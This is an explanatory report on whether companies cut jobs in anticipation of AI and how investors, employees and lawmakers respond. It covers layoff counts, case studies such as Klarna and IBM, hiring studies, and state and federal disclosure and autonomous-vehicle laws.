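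Experiments now under way may help show whether students do what they say they will. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*, which runs until the end of December 2026, gives participants randomly chosen information about AI's effect on jobs or on the fields they are considering, then asks about their preferences. *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices* randomizes which material 40 classrooms in two Chinese high schools receive. Chuan et al. (2026), in *Adapting to AI*, plan to tell some undergraduates at a large American state university how generative AI has changed various occupations and give the others unrelated information. They will then use university records to see which courses, majors and degrees the students choose, and whether those who say they are changing subject actually do.

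## Do companies cut jobs for what AI may do later, and do investors reward them?

Some companies cut jobs in anticipation of AI, but their announcements rarely show how many jobs they cut for that reason, and investors have not rewarded the average AI layoff. The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas. American employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026 and attributed 28% of them to AI and a third to market and economic conditions, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) puts the AI cuts at 20,992, more than 16 times October's number.

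### What Challenger counts

| | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 721,677 | 4,247 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 761,358 | 12,742 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 1,206,374 | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| 2026, to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 20.6% |

The total fell so sharply in 2026 partly because the 2025 figure included about 300,000 government jobs. Outside government, employers announced 22% fewer cuts from January to November than in the same months of 2025. Cuts they attributed to AI rose by 160%, while other cuts fell by about 35%. Some of this shift is probably relabeling, since a company that would have cited restructuring in 2024 can now cite AI. Other causes of layoffs, such as tariffs, may also have eased.

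Challenger, Gray & Christmas takes the reason for each job cut from the employer's announcement and does not check it, according to Human Resources Director. The 28 reasons listed in its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) add up exactly to the year's total, so each cut appears under only one reason, even if the company had several. The report lists 20,219 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

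The reason a company gives for its layoffs therefore determines how Challenger classifies them. In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce. Amazon then cut 14,000 jobs in October and 16,000 in January. Jassy blamed the first round on "culture" and too many layers of management, according to Fortune's *AI washing and forever layoffs* (2026). The January announcement did not mention AI, CFO Dive reported. Challenger can't have attributed those 16,000 cuts to AI, because its AI total for that month was under 11,000. If Jassy's forecast did influence the layoffs, Challenger's AI count misses them.

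The count also mixes jobs that end next week with jobs that may end years from now, so a few large announcements can move the monthly figure a great deal. CME Group (2026), an exchange operator that summarizes economic data, advises caution because of this mixing. AI's share of announced cuts has fallen and risen in a way that software's abilities have not. It rose from 7% in January to 40% in May, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). It was about 6% from August to October, then jumped to 28% in November.

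The 142,393 announced cuts attributed to AI are also less than 1% of all layoffs in the same 11 months, since American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people a month. But the count leaves out jobs that companies never advertised or did not refill. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI caused a net loss of 5,000 to 10,000 jobs a month in the most exposed American industries in 2025, according to Reuters' *Global Companies Cutting Jobs to Invest in AI* (2026). That adds up to 60,000 to 120,000 jobs, somewhat more than employers announced that year.

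Business was also weak when the AI figure jumped in November. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, while forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

### What companies claimed

Some companies that cut jobs say AI already does the work, others say they need the money for AI, and others expect AI to do the work later. Challenger's AI category can include all three.

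| Company | Main claim | What it announced |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, 2025 | AI already does the work | About 4,000 fewer customer support jobs |
| Block, February 2026 | AI already does the work | 4,000 layoffs |
| Meta, 2026 | Savings to pay for AI | 8,000 layoffs |
| Procter & Gamble, November 2026 | Automation will do the work later | 20% to 30% fewer product-supply staff by 2030 |
| Qantas, 2026 | A mixture | 850 job cuts, with some work going to contractors abroad |

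Some companies cut jobs to pay for AI. AI causes these layoffs through its cost rather than its abilities, so they can happen before the technology works. Microsoft and Meta have both said they had to reduce staff to free up cash, according to *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026). Amazon expected to invest more than $200 billion in 2026, 60% more than the year before, much of it in data centers. CME Group reported that Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of the layoff-tracking firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said the money for these jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the workers.

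Procter & Gamble is the clearest recent case of a company cutting jobs for the future. It plans to shrink its product-supply workforce, the people who make and ship its goods, by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts in November, up from 2,304 a year earlier. Cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 to 15,790 over the same period. Procter & Gamble's plan probably accounts for most of both increases. If Challenger filed it under AI, one company's four-year plan also explains most of the increase in cuts attributed to AI.

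The plan is specific enough to check in 2030, but it doesn't require many layoffs. Cutting a quarter of the staff over four years means losing about 7% a year, and retirements and resignations might cover much of that. The company could also slow the cuts if the machines work less well than expected. The claim also covers more than AI, since factories and warehouses have been automating for decades without language models.

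Block's announcement described software already in use. The layoffs cut its workforce from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. But Block had fewer than 4,000 employees in 2019, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, conceded that it had hired too many people during the pandemic. On the day of the layoffs, Block also raised its profit forecast for the year, which could reflect excellent tools or earlier over-hiring.

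The union's charge of AI washing at Qantas is easier to test. If contractors abroad are doing the work a year from now, the airline moved those jobs rather than automating them. Companies often give several reasons for layoffs. Pinterest and the chemical maker Dow attributed theirs partly to AI, according to CBS News.

### What became of the jobs

Nobody systematically tracks whether AI took over the jobs that companies said it would. The best-documented cases are a few companies whose plans drew early attention.

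In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office jobs. He thought AI and automation could replace about 7,800 of them over five years. Two years later he said AI had done the work of a couple of hundred human resources staff, and that IBM's total employment had risen because it had hired more programmers and salespeople. In early 2026 IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. The software replaced far fewer staff than the forecast suggested by that point, and the savings paid for other jobs.

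The Swedish payments company Klarna said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Klarna had stopped hiring, and its workforce fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to 3,400 two years later, mostly because it didn't replace people who left. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again. The company did not return to its old size, so its claim was exaggerated but not false.

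Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts faster. In July 2025 it said a new voice bot had made 45 customer service jobs unnecessary. The union disputed this at Australia's workplace tribunal, saying calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime. In August the bank apologized, admitted it had misjudged its needs, and let the staff keep their jobs. The union could check the claim within weeks because its members answered the phones and it had access to the tribunal.

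Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he needed "less heads" in customer support, according to Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026). The company cut 4,000 support positions but said it had moved hundreds of the support staff into sales and other work, so the cuts didn't put 4,000 people out of work.

The few cases of rehiring may be unusual. The workforce data company Visier found in 2025 that about 5% of laid-off employees later returned to the same employer, but that figure covers layoffs for any reason and leaves out companies that hire different people for the same work, perhaps in a country with lower wages. Gartner, a research firm that sells advice on the subject, predicted in February 2026 that half of the companies that had cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027, often under new job titles.

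### What executives have seen and what they expect

Executives mostly describe AI's effect on jobs as still to come. *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) cites an Atlanta Federal Reserve study in which about 90% of executives thought AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. In a related survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, published in February 2026, more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

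The New York Federal Reserve found a similar gap among service firms in its region in 2025. Only 1% said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months, but 13% expected to do so in the next six. AI agents have improved greatly since both surveys, so more companies have probably seen gains by now. But when surveyed, many managers were planning for savings they had not yet made.

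Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion to find out whether companies that gained more from AI also cut more jobs. Among those that had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported workforce reductions, and reductions were about as common at companies with high returns as at companies with poor ones, Angelo reports. If companies cut jobs only once the software could do the work, those with the best results should have cut more often. But the survey doesn't show that they all acted on forecasts. A company whose AI project failed might cut staff to recover the money, and a company whose project succeeded might keep its staff and sell more.

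In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms how they expected AI to affect hiring over the next two years. The firms were in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes software companies, media agencies and tax consultants. Among firms that hire at each level, managers expected the following:

| | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
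|---|---|---|
| Less hiring | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| More hiring | 5.5% | 10.1% |

The expected cuts in entry-level hiring are mostly slight. On a scale from 1 (a substantial decrease) to 5 (a substantial increase), managers' average answer for entry-level staff was 2.68, which implies that 6% to 11% of firms expected a substantial decrease. The survey over-represents large firms, and only about 12% of the firms contacted took part.

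Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment. They asked managers to imagine a lasting need for extra staff and randomly varied the work involved. Half read about standardized tasks such as data maintenance, and half about tasks that needed judgment, such as preparing individual recommendations. On a five-point scale, managers who read about the judgment tasks were 0.54 points less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. They apparently considered what the junior would do, rather than reacting to general claims that AI replaces juniors. But the choice was hypothetical. Two thirds of the managers also used AI at least several times a week, so their answers draw on experience as well as expectation.

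### What happens when employers learn that jobs are automatable

*Beliefs about Bots*, the experiment with German tax advisors, comes closer to isolating an announcement effect on employers. Between November 2024 and April 2025, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar surveyed 1,736 advisors, most of them running small firms. Respondents first guessed the share of core tasks that machines could do in each of four tax occupations. A randomly chosen three quarters of them then saw the Federal Employment Agency's figures for some or all of the occupations. Those figures were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisors and 57% for auditors.

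Nearly everyone had underestimated the figure for tax clerks. Seeing all four figures raised the average estimate by 13 percentage points for clerks and by 9 points for tax advisors. The advisors changed several of their plans and expectations as a result.

| | Without the information | Change caused by the new beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Planned dismissals, share of staff | 23.1% | No detectable change |
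| Planned hiring, share of staff | 13.6% | No detectable change |
| Expected profit growth | 10.4% | +2.6 points |
| Expected wage growth | 6.3% | +0.3 points |
| Firms planning staff training | 76% | About +5 points |

The employers expected to earn more from their existing staff and to share little of the gain with them. Brüll and colleagues then matched respondents to job advertisements and found no change in the vacancies these employers posted.

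The result shows that a credible claim about automation does not automatically lead to layoffs, but tax offices are an unusually favorable case for workers. Germany had more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in 2023, so an employer who dismissed one might not find another. The government also sets fees for many tax services, so an office that works faster can serve more clients without cutting its prices. An American software company that hired too many people in 2021 has neither of these reasons to keep its staff. Half the tax firms had nine employees or fewer, and none had shareholders waiting for a return on a large AI investment.

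### Why did companies stop hiring beginners?

Companies can act on a forecast more quietly by not hiring. Suppose it costs 20 to recruit and train a beginner, who then earns the firm 15 a year for two years, for a gain of 10. If p is the chance that software will take over the work after the first year, the expected gain is

15 + (1 − p) × 15 − 20 = 10 − 15p

This falls to zero when p is two thirds. A firm that puts the chance at 70% won't hire the beginner, even though no software can do the job yet. It may decide not to hire at lower odds too, because it can still hire next year if the software falls short. An experienced recruit who costs 10 and earns the firm 15 in the first year is worth hiring whatever the firm expects. Anticipation should therefore hurt young workers most, which is also what we would expect if AI were already doing simple tasks.

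The timing of the fall in hiring is more useful evidence than the workers' ages. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses administrative records that link workers to employers to compare industries in each state by their exposure to AI. Hiring of people aged 22 to 24 dropped in the most exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Over the next ten quarters, employment in this age group fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of state-industry pairs, after adjustment for other factors, while it held steady in less exposed industries. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the workforce had shrunk, so the same number of hires made up a larger share of it.

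An immediate drop in hiring is hard to explain by AI replacing workers. In the fall of 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, fewer than 4% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Some employees were using it without telling anyone, and programmers already had coding assistants, but early versions of these tools made too many mistakes to replace many graduates within weeks. Employers who held off hiring to see what AI would become could have caused a drop that fast, but so could something else that happened in late 2022.

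Higher interest rates may explain part of the relative fall in young people's employment. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% in 2023, and the working paper estimates that unexpected changes in monetary policy account for up to a quarter of the fall. It finds no evidence that these changes explain the sudden drop in hiring. Over-hiring may also have contributed, especially in technology, where companies had recruited heavily in 2021. But the link between AI exposure and less hiring of young people appears in most sectors, so over-hiring in technology can't be the whole explanation.

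A more serious problem is that some estimates show hiring and employment trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, before ChatGPT, possibly because of remote work. Rost and Stephany cite research by Lambert and Schindler, who found that jobs exposed to AI are often jobs that can be done from home, and that the link between AI and lower junior hiring weakens once both factors are considered. A company may avoid hiring beginners it can't train in person, whatever it thinks of AI. Rost and Stephany also cite a study by Fairlie and Wu that found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American college graduates. Another study, covering job advertisements in 110 economies, found that advertising fell in exposed occupations, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors.

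Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't might separate the effects of using AI from the effects of anticipating it. In 2025, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard made this comparison with data on about 285,000 American firms. They found that from 2023 onward, junior employment fell at firms adopting generative AI relative to other firms, mainly because the adopters hired less. That suggests use mattered. However, they identified adopters by job advertisements for people to bring generative AI into the business, and the managers who placed those advertisements were probably also the most optimistic about what AI would soon do.

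Anticipation, or something that merely coincided with ChatGPT, therefore explains the first months of the decline better than substitution does. Substitution becomes more plausible for later years because the tools improved and companies learned to use them. A company that stopped hiring juniors in 2023 because of a forecast may have software that does their work by 2026, and its employment records would look the same throughout.

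### What share prices show

Block's shares rose about 17% the day after it announced the layoffs, but it published good results and a higher profit forecast at the same time, which may explain part of the rise. Shares of Allbirds, a struggling sneaker maker, rose about 600% after the company announced a shift to AI, according to CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs*. Such cases may have led to the view, repeated in *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026), that presenting layoffs as part of an AI strategy often lifts a company's shares.

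Investors don't reward the average company for announcing AI layoffs. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues studied hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by American public companies over five years. The average return on AI layoff announcements was close to zero, and the reaction to more than half of them was negative or near zero. Ma also found that AI layoff announcements became more common as AI investment announcements did.

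An average reaction near zero suggests that mentioning AI adds little, though investors may still have responded to the news. A layoff can signal lower costs or falling sales, and investors may have expected some of these layoffs already. Henry Farber and Kevin Hallock studied layoff announcements by large American companies from 1970 to 1999 and found that the typical reaction was slightly negative and became less so over time. Ma's account of the results compares the reaction to AI layoffs only with zero. It would be more useful to compare it with the reaction to similar layoffs that companies explained in other ways.

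The television network CNBC followed share prices for longer. According to briefs.co's *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026), it tracked 23 companies that had tied layoffs to AI, and by May 15, 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day they announced the cuts. Those 13 had fallen by about 25% on average. The other ten would have had to rise by an average of about 33% for the group to break even.

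The tally is weaker evidence than Ma's study because it doesn't account for how the shares would have moved without the job cuts. Nike was down about 35%, but it had been struggling to sell shoes. Salesforce had lost about 32%, and Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, 54%. Both sell services that AI may replace, and investors were marking down such companies in early 2026 whether or not they had cut jobs. The list also seems carelessly compiled, since it supposedly covers S&P 500 companies and Fiverr isn't one.

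Employees reacted more clearly than investors. Ma and his colleagues analyzed millions of employees' Glassdoor reviews. Comments about AI were much more negative than reviews in general, and fear for one's job was the most critical topic. When a company announced layoffs due to AI, its employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative. Reviewers may be unhappier than their colleagues, but that can't easily explain the change in tone after an announcement. Executives discussing AI in about 10,000 earnings calls, by contrast, were consistently optimistic, and their optimism had no significant relationship to their companies' productivity.

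### Why announce AI layoffs if the shares don't rise?

A company that attributes layoffs to AI benefits even if its share price doesn't move, provided that admitting to falling sales would have lowered the price. Few rules require American employers to prove the reason they give for layoffs.

Ma argues that managers who have spent heavily on AI must show a return, and that lower payroll costs appear in the accounts sooner than better products do. Some companies in his study cut jobs first to fund their AI investment, so they did not need the announcement to lift their share price.

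A few large share-price gains may also tempt managers to announce job cuts even when the average gain is zero. Suppose one announcement in ten raises the share price by 18% and the other nine lower it by 2% each. The average change is zero, but an executive paid in stock options gains a lot from the large rise and loses much less from the small falls, because an option can't be worth less than zero. An executive who thinks the company resembles Block will expect the large rise.

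An AI layoff also shows the remaining staff that the company is willing to replace people, which could lead them to ask for less in the next round of pay talks, as the threat effect predicts. No study has measured whether pay at these companies grew more slowly afterwards. If it did, the companies would gain from the announcements even if their software never worked as promised, though lower morale might offset some of that gain.

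## Do lawmakers act on automation before it works?

Lawmakers often act before a technology works, though they have done more to encourage automation than to protect the people it might replace. American states began passing laws on self-driving cars in 2011, about nine years before the public could hail a driverless taxi.

### Laws for cars that still needed drivers

Nevada passed the first law on self-driving cars in June 2011, after Google hired a lobbyist there. Google promised fewer crashes because computers don't get drunk or fall asleep. By autumn 2010, its test cars had driven about 140,000 miles, always with a person ready to take over. California followed in 2012, when Governor Jerry Brown signed its law at Google's headquarters. At the signing, Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Paid driverless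 rides began in California about ten years after the signing.

Brin's mistake did little damage because the law left most of the rules to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which could revise them as the cars improved. By 2023, 29 states had laws on autonomous vehicles (Roberts 2023, *Autonomous Shockwaves Start to Hit Home*).

Some states competed for self-driving car companies by imposing fewer requirements on them. In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a testing permit. When California canceled the cars' registrations, Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor had told state agencies to support such tests. In 2018 a car in Uber's Arizona test program killed a pedestrian.

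In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. It would have stopped states from setting their own rules on how self-driving cars were built and performed. It would also have let each manufacturer eventually sell up to 100,000 cars a year, up from 2,500, that did not meet ordinary safety standards, such as those that assume a steering wheel. Carmakers, Waymo, Uber and Lyft lobbied for it, arguing that human error caused most road deaths and that fifty sets of rules would delay technology that could prevent them. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, wanted heavy trucks left out, and the House agreed. When the House voted, test cars on public roads still had a person at the wheel. Waymo first ran cars with no one in the driver's seat that autumn, in Arizona.

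Several Democratic senators held up a similar bill over safety, and it lapsed at the end of 2018. The delay probably did the industry little harm at first, because no company had close to 100,000 driverless cars to sell in 2019 or 2020. Now that thousands are on the road, Congress is considering a new SELF DRIVE Act, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

### Heavy trucks in California

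California's first testing rules, from 2014, excluded vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. The exclusion had little effect on developers at first because hardly anyone was working on a heavy self-driving truck. That changed in 2016, when Uber's subsidiary Otto sent a truckload of beer 120 miles down a Colorado highway with the driver out of his seat. Other states allowed such tests, and Texas became a center for them (Lockridge, 2024, *California Wants Input on Autonomous Truck Regs*).

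By 2023 the department was preparing to lift the ban. Legislators responded with a bill to require a trained person in every self-driving truck over 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters backed the bill on grounds of safety and jobs, relying on a 2018 study in which Viscelli warned that without government action automation would replace well-paid trucking jobs with poor ones. Roberts reported that an adviser to Governor Gavin Newsom told lawmakers that California "cannot risk stifling innovation" and that Texas and Arizona were trying to lure its companies away.

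During this debate, no company had a regular driverless service with heavy trucks on American highways, though the developer TuSimple had made runs in Arizona with nobody on board since December 2021.

California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Newsom vetoed the bill as unnecessary. Legislators passed a similar bill in 2024, and the next day the department published draft rules that would allow the trucks. Newsom vetoed that bill too.

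California's DMV lifted its ban on heavy autonomous trucks on April 28, 2026, a year after Aurora's first driverless runs in Texas. The new rules, described in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require a developer to test heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Ten trucks that each drove 100,000 miles a year would take a year to finish both phases.

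California's ban kept driverless trucks off the state's highways, but it probably saved few jobs, since driverless trucks had replaced hardly any drivers in Texas either. The ban seems to have mainly affected where companies tested their trucks.

### Asking employers about AI

On AI and jobs, American lawmakers have mostly asked for information, and have justified this partly with executives' forecasts. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who sponsors a federal reporting bill, has said that experts project unemployment of 10–20% within five years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had forecast the same range in May 2025.

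Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 951* (2026), an analysis of a state bill on layoffs, that Amodei shared Ford chief executive Jim Farley's belief that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers. Amodei had been talking about entry-level jobs, so the analysis overstated his forecast. It also cites the Resume.org survey of hiring managers who play up AI, so legislators had reason to be wary of employers' explanations.

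| Measure | What employers report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's question on mass-layoff notices | Whether automation contributed, and which technology | In use since March 2025 |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other new technology | In force since October |
| California's SB 951 | Which job functions automation will take over, if it is a substantial cause of the layoffs | Signed September 30; takes effect July 2027 |
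| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Each year, jobs cut, left unfilled or created because of AI | Passed in June; awaiting the governor |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Layoffs related to AI | In a Senate committee; House version introduced in June |

In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul announced that New York employers would have to disclose whether AI had played a part in mass layoffs, so that the state would have real data, according to Clark and Foreman's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*. A WARN notice, named after the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, gives staff and the government advance warning of a mass layoff. New York's form now has a box for "technological innovation or automation", and an employer that ticks it has to name the technology.

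More than 160 companies filed layoff notices in the first year or so, and none ticked the box for automation, National Law Review (2026) reported. If each company had a 3% chance of both thinking automation contributed and being willing to say so, the chance of no ticks would be less than 1%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be about 20%. The result is therefore consistent with AI layoffs being concentrated in a few large companies, but not with many employers acting on AI and reporting it candidly.

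Employers also have little reason to tick the box. Citing AI in a press release can make a layoff sound modern, but citing it on a state form doesn't benefit the company and may prompt questions from a union. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the question is "only going to be a checkbox" until the state explains what counts and whether employers must answer.

California's law has a similar weakness, because an employer that blames layoffs on restructuring gives fewer details than one that blames automation. The law is also much weaker than the early drafts described in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and business groups opposed it. One draft required 90 days' notice before automation displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less, and gave displaced workers at larger companies the first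 chance at other jobs there. The final law keeps the existing thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026).

Legislators also dropped a requirement that companies tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Those notices might have shown more of the effects of automation announcements than the layoff notices will, because a company can act on a forecast by not hiring.

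New York's second measure would require public companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on jobs they eliminated by choosing not to refill them because of AI, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Senator George Borrello, who voted against it, asked how anyone would know. He wasn't sure whether using ChatGPT to write an advertisement instead of hiring someone would count, according to Observer Today's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). He has a point, because the employer would have to report on a hire that never happened. Hochul has until the end of the year to decide, and the first reports would be due on March 1, 2027, according to National Law Review.

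Hawley and the Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) that November, and it went to the Senate's labor committee. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Warner has since asked federal agencies to add questions about AI to their labor surveys (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026). Surveys may work better than asking companies to explain their own layoffs, because agencies can promise confidentiality and include employers that have not laid anyone off.

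Other proposals go further than reporting. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. Within months, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers (Chueri and Törnberg 2026, *Meeting the Coming Wave*).

### What politicians and voters want

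Sanders is unusual among politicians. Chueri and Törnberg used language models to classify the passages on AI and work in about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. When speakers proposed a response, 55.2% of the mentions concerned investment and adoption, 21.8% regulation or restriction, 20.6% training, and only 2.3% compensation for workers who lose out. The radical left supported restriction most clearly. Radical-right parties mostly joined the mainstream right in promoting AI, although workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right.

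Compensation may be rare because few people can yet show that they lost a job to AI. Lawmakers can justify investment with just a forecast that their country will fall behind. But speeches are only a loose guide to laws, and even in 2026 fewer than 1% of speeches dealt with AI and work.

Support for regulating AI rose among American local officials between 2022 and 2023, from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, so officials may have been reacting to a product they had tried. Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, was the only AI policy that met strong opposition.

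Experiments with voters suggest that forecasts of automation alone do little to change their policy views. In three studies, political scientist Baobao Zhang raised people's awareness of workplace automation, but this did not make them less opposed to globalization or more supportive of policies to prepare workers for automation, according to Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that participants kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater risk to jobs.

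Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik asked Americans how the government should respond to layoffs with various causes, and found that support for import protection rose even when the cause was new technology. Voters alarmed by robots may therefore ask for tariffs, which would not address automation and could make automating at home more attractive.

The way politicians talk about automation seems to affect support for redistribution more than the risk does. Jeffrey, in *Automation and the Future of Work*, told people how vulnerable they were to automation and asked whether they supported redistribution. Their support stayed the same or fell as they felt more vulnerable. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Automation and the future of work*, some participants also read an argument that the rich gain from automation at workers' expense. That raised support for several redistributive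 policies, especially among the more educated. People who think a company is entitled to buy a better machine have little reason to want the government to step in, even if they are worried.

An unchanged average can also hide opposing shifts in opinion. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany reassuring findings, which changed the policies they wanted in opposite directions, depending on their prior beliefs. Some other experiments have found stronger effects on political attitudes, so the evidence is mixed.

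If voters react this weakly, forecasts probably influence legislation mainly through organized groups. This fits what happened in California, where unions sponsored or backed the bills on trucks and layoffs, and technology companies lobbied for the right to test.

### The case for acting early, and the case against

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to change when it is new, before anyone knows what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, companies have built around it and changing it is expensive.

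The Cruise case shows the value of acting early. California could suspend the company's driverless permits three weeks after the San Francisco accident because the state had required permits long before any robotaxi service existed. If lawmakers had waited for a working robotaxi, they would have had to write the rules after the accident, when Cruise already had customers.

The bills to require a person in every truck show the risk of acting early, because the rule's effects depend on how automation develops. UC Davis MoSAIC Initiative's *Autonomous Trucking* considers three possible futures, in which automation is gradual, shared between people and machines, or complete. A person in the cab makes sense if automation is gradual. If it is shared and people drive only the local stretches, as Viscelli expected, the rule would remove most of the saving and, with it, some of the new local jobs.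 D'Agostino (2026) interviewed 18 experts for *Autonomous Trucking Combined with Appropriate Policy Could Increase Job Quality* and concludes that people will keep a role in trucking and that policy will affect how good their jobs are. Delaying driverless trucks would also have given drivers more time to retire or retrain, which is not part of the safety argument for the bills.

California's test-mile requirement doesn't depend on a forecast, because it takes effect when a developer has a truck ready, whether in 2027 or 2040. Reporting rules also do little harm if the forecast turns out to be wrong, as long as nobody takes 160 blank boxes on the forms as proof that AI has cost no jobs. A ban, or the cancellation of a railway in expectation of robotaxis, is much harder to reverse.

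### Penalties for false claims about AI

Governments can also make announcements more reliable by punishing false ones. American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about facts that matter to them. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces that law, settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders. According to the SEC, the vast majority of orders still needed human help, and for a time Presto did not disclose that the units in restaurants ran on another company's speech technology. The SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but did not fine it, partly because of its poor finances.

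Presto described what its system already did, so investigators could compare the claim with how restaurants handled orders. Forecasts are much harder to punish. The safe harbor for forecasts limits private lawsuits, not SEC cases, but the SEC would still have to show, for example, that a company hid facts that undermined its prediction. Stricter enforcement could therefore push executives from saying "our software does this work" to saying "we expect it to", which nobody can disprove for years.

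Securities law also protects investors rather than workers. An employer with no outside shareholders can tell its staff that robots are coming without worrying about the SEC, and labor law restrains it mainly when it ties the warning to a union vote. Layoff notices could make it easier to enforce securities law against public companies. If a company tells investors that AI replaced 500 people in New York but leaves the automation box blank on its notice for the same layoff, the SEC could ask why the two statements conflict.

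## Can an announcement bring about, or hold back, the automation it predicts?

An announcement can bring automation forward by scaring people away from an occupation, if the resulting shortage of workers makes machines worth buying. It can hold automation back by turning staff or lawmakers against the machines, or by lowering pay so far that machines save little. There is evidence for several steps in the first process, but no study has followed an announcement through to a purchase.

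### A machine that pays only because people fear a better one

The young man in the obsolescence-rent example could earn 50 in a safe job. He wanted 55.3 to enter an occupation where he saw a 30% chance that machines would cut pay to 20. Suppose those figures are yearly pay, and employers in the occupation can already buy a machine that does the job for 54 a year. At first they ignore it, because a worker costs 50. Then a well-known executive predicts that much better machines are coming, and recruits ask for 55.3. The existing machine is now cheaper than a new recruit, so employers buy one whenever a worker retires, even though the machine has not improved.

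Recruits fear a machine so cheap that their pay would fall to 20, but employers buy one that costs 54, and a worker competing with that machine can still earn up to 54. The predicted fall in pay comes only if sales of this mediocre machine help pay for a much cheaper one.

Belief in the prediction affects whether employers buy the machine only when it costs between 50 and 55.3. They would buy a cheaper one anyway, and they would not buy a more expensive one even during the scare. The prediction therefore brings the purchase forward by the time the cost takes to fall through that range, which is about a year if the cost falls by 10% a year and about two years if it falls by 5%. The prediction could matter for much longer if progress stalled while the cost was in that range.

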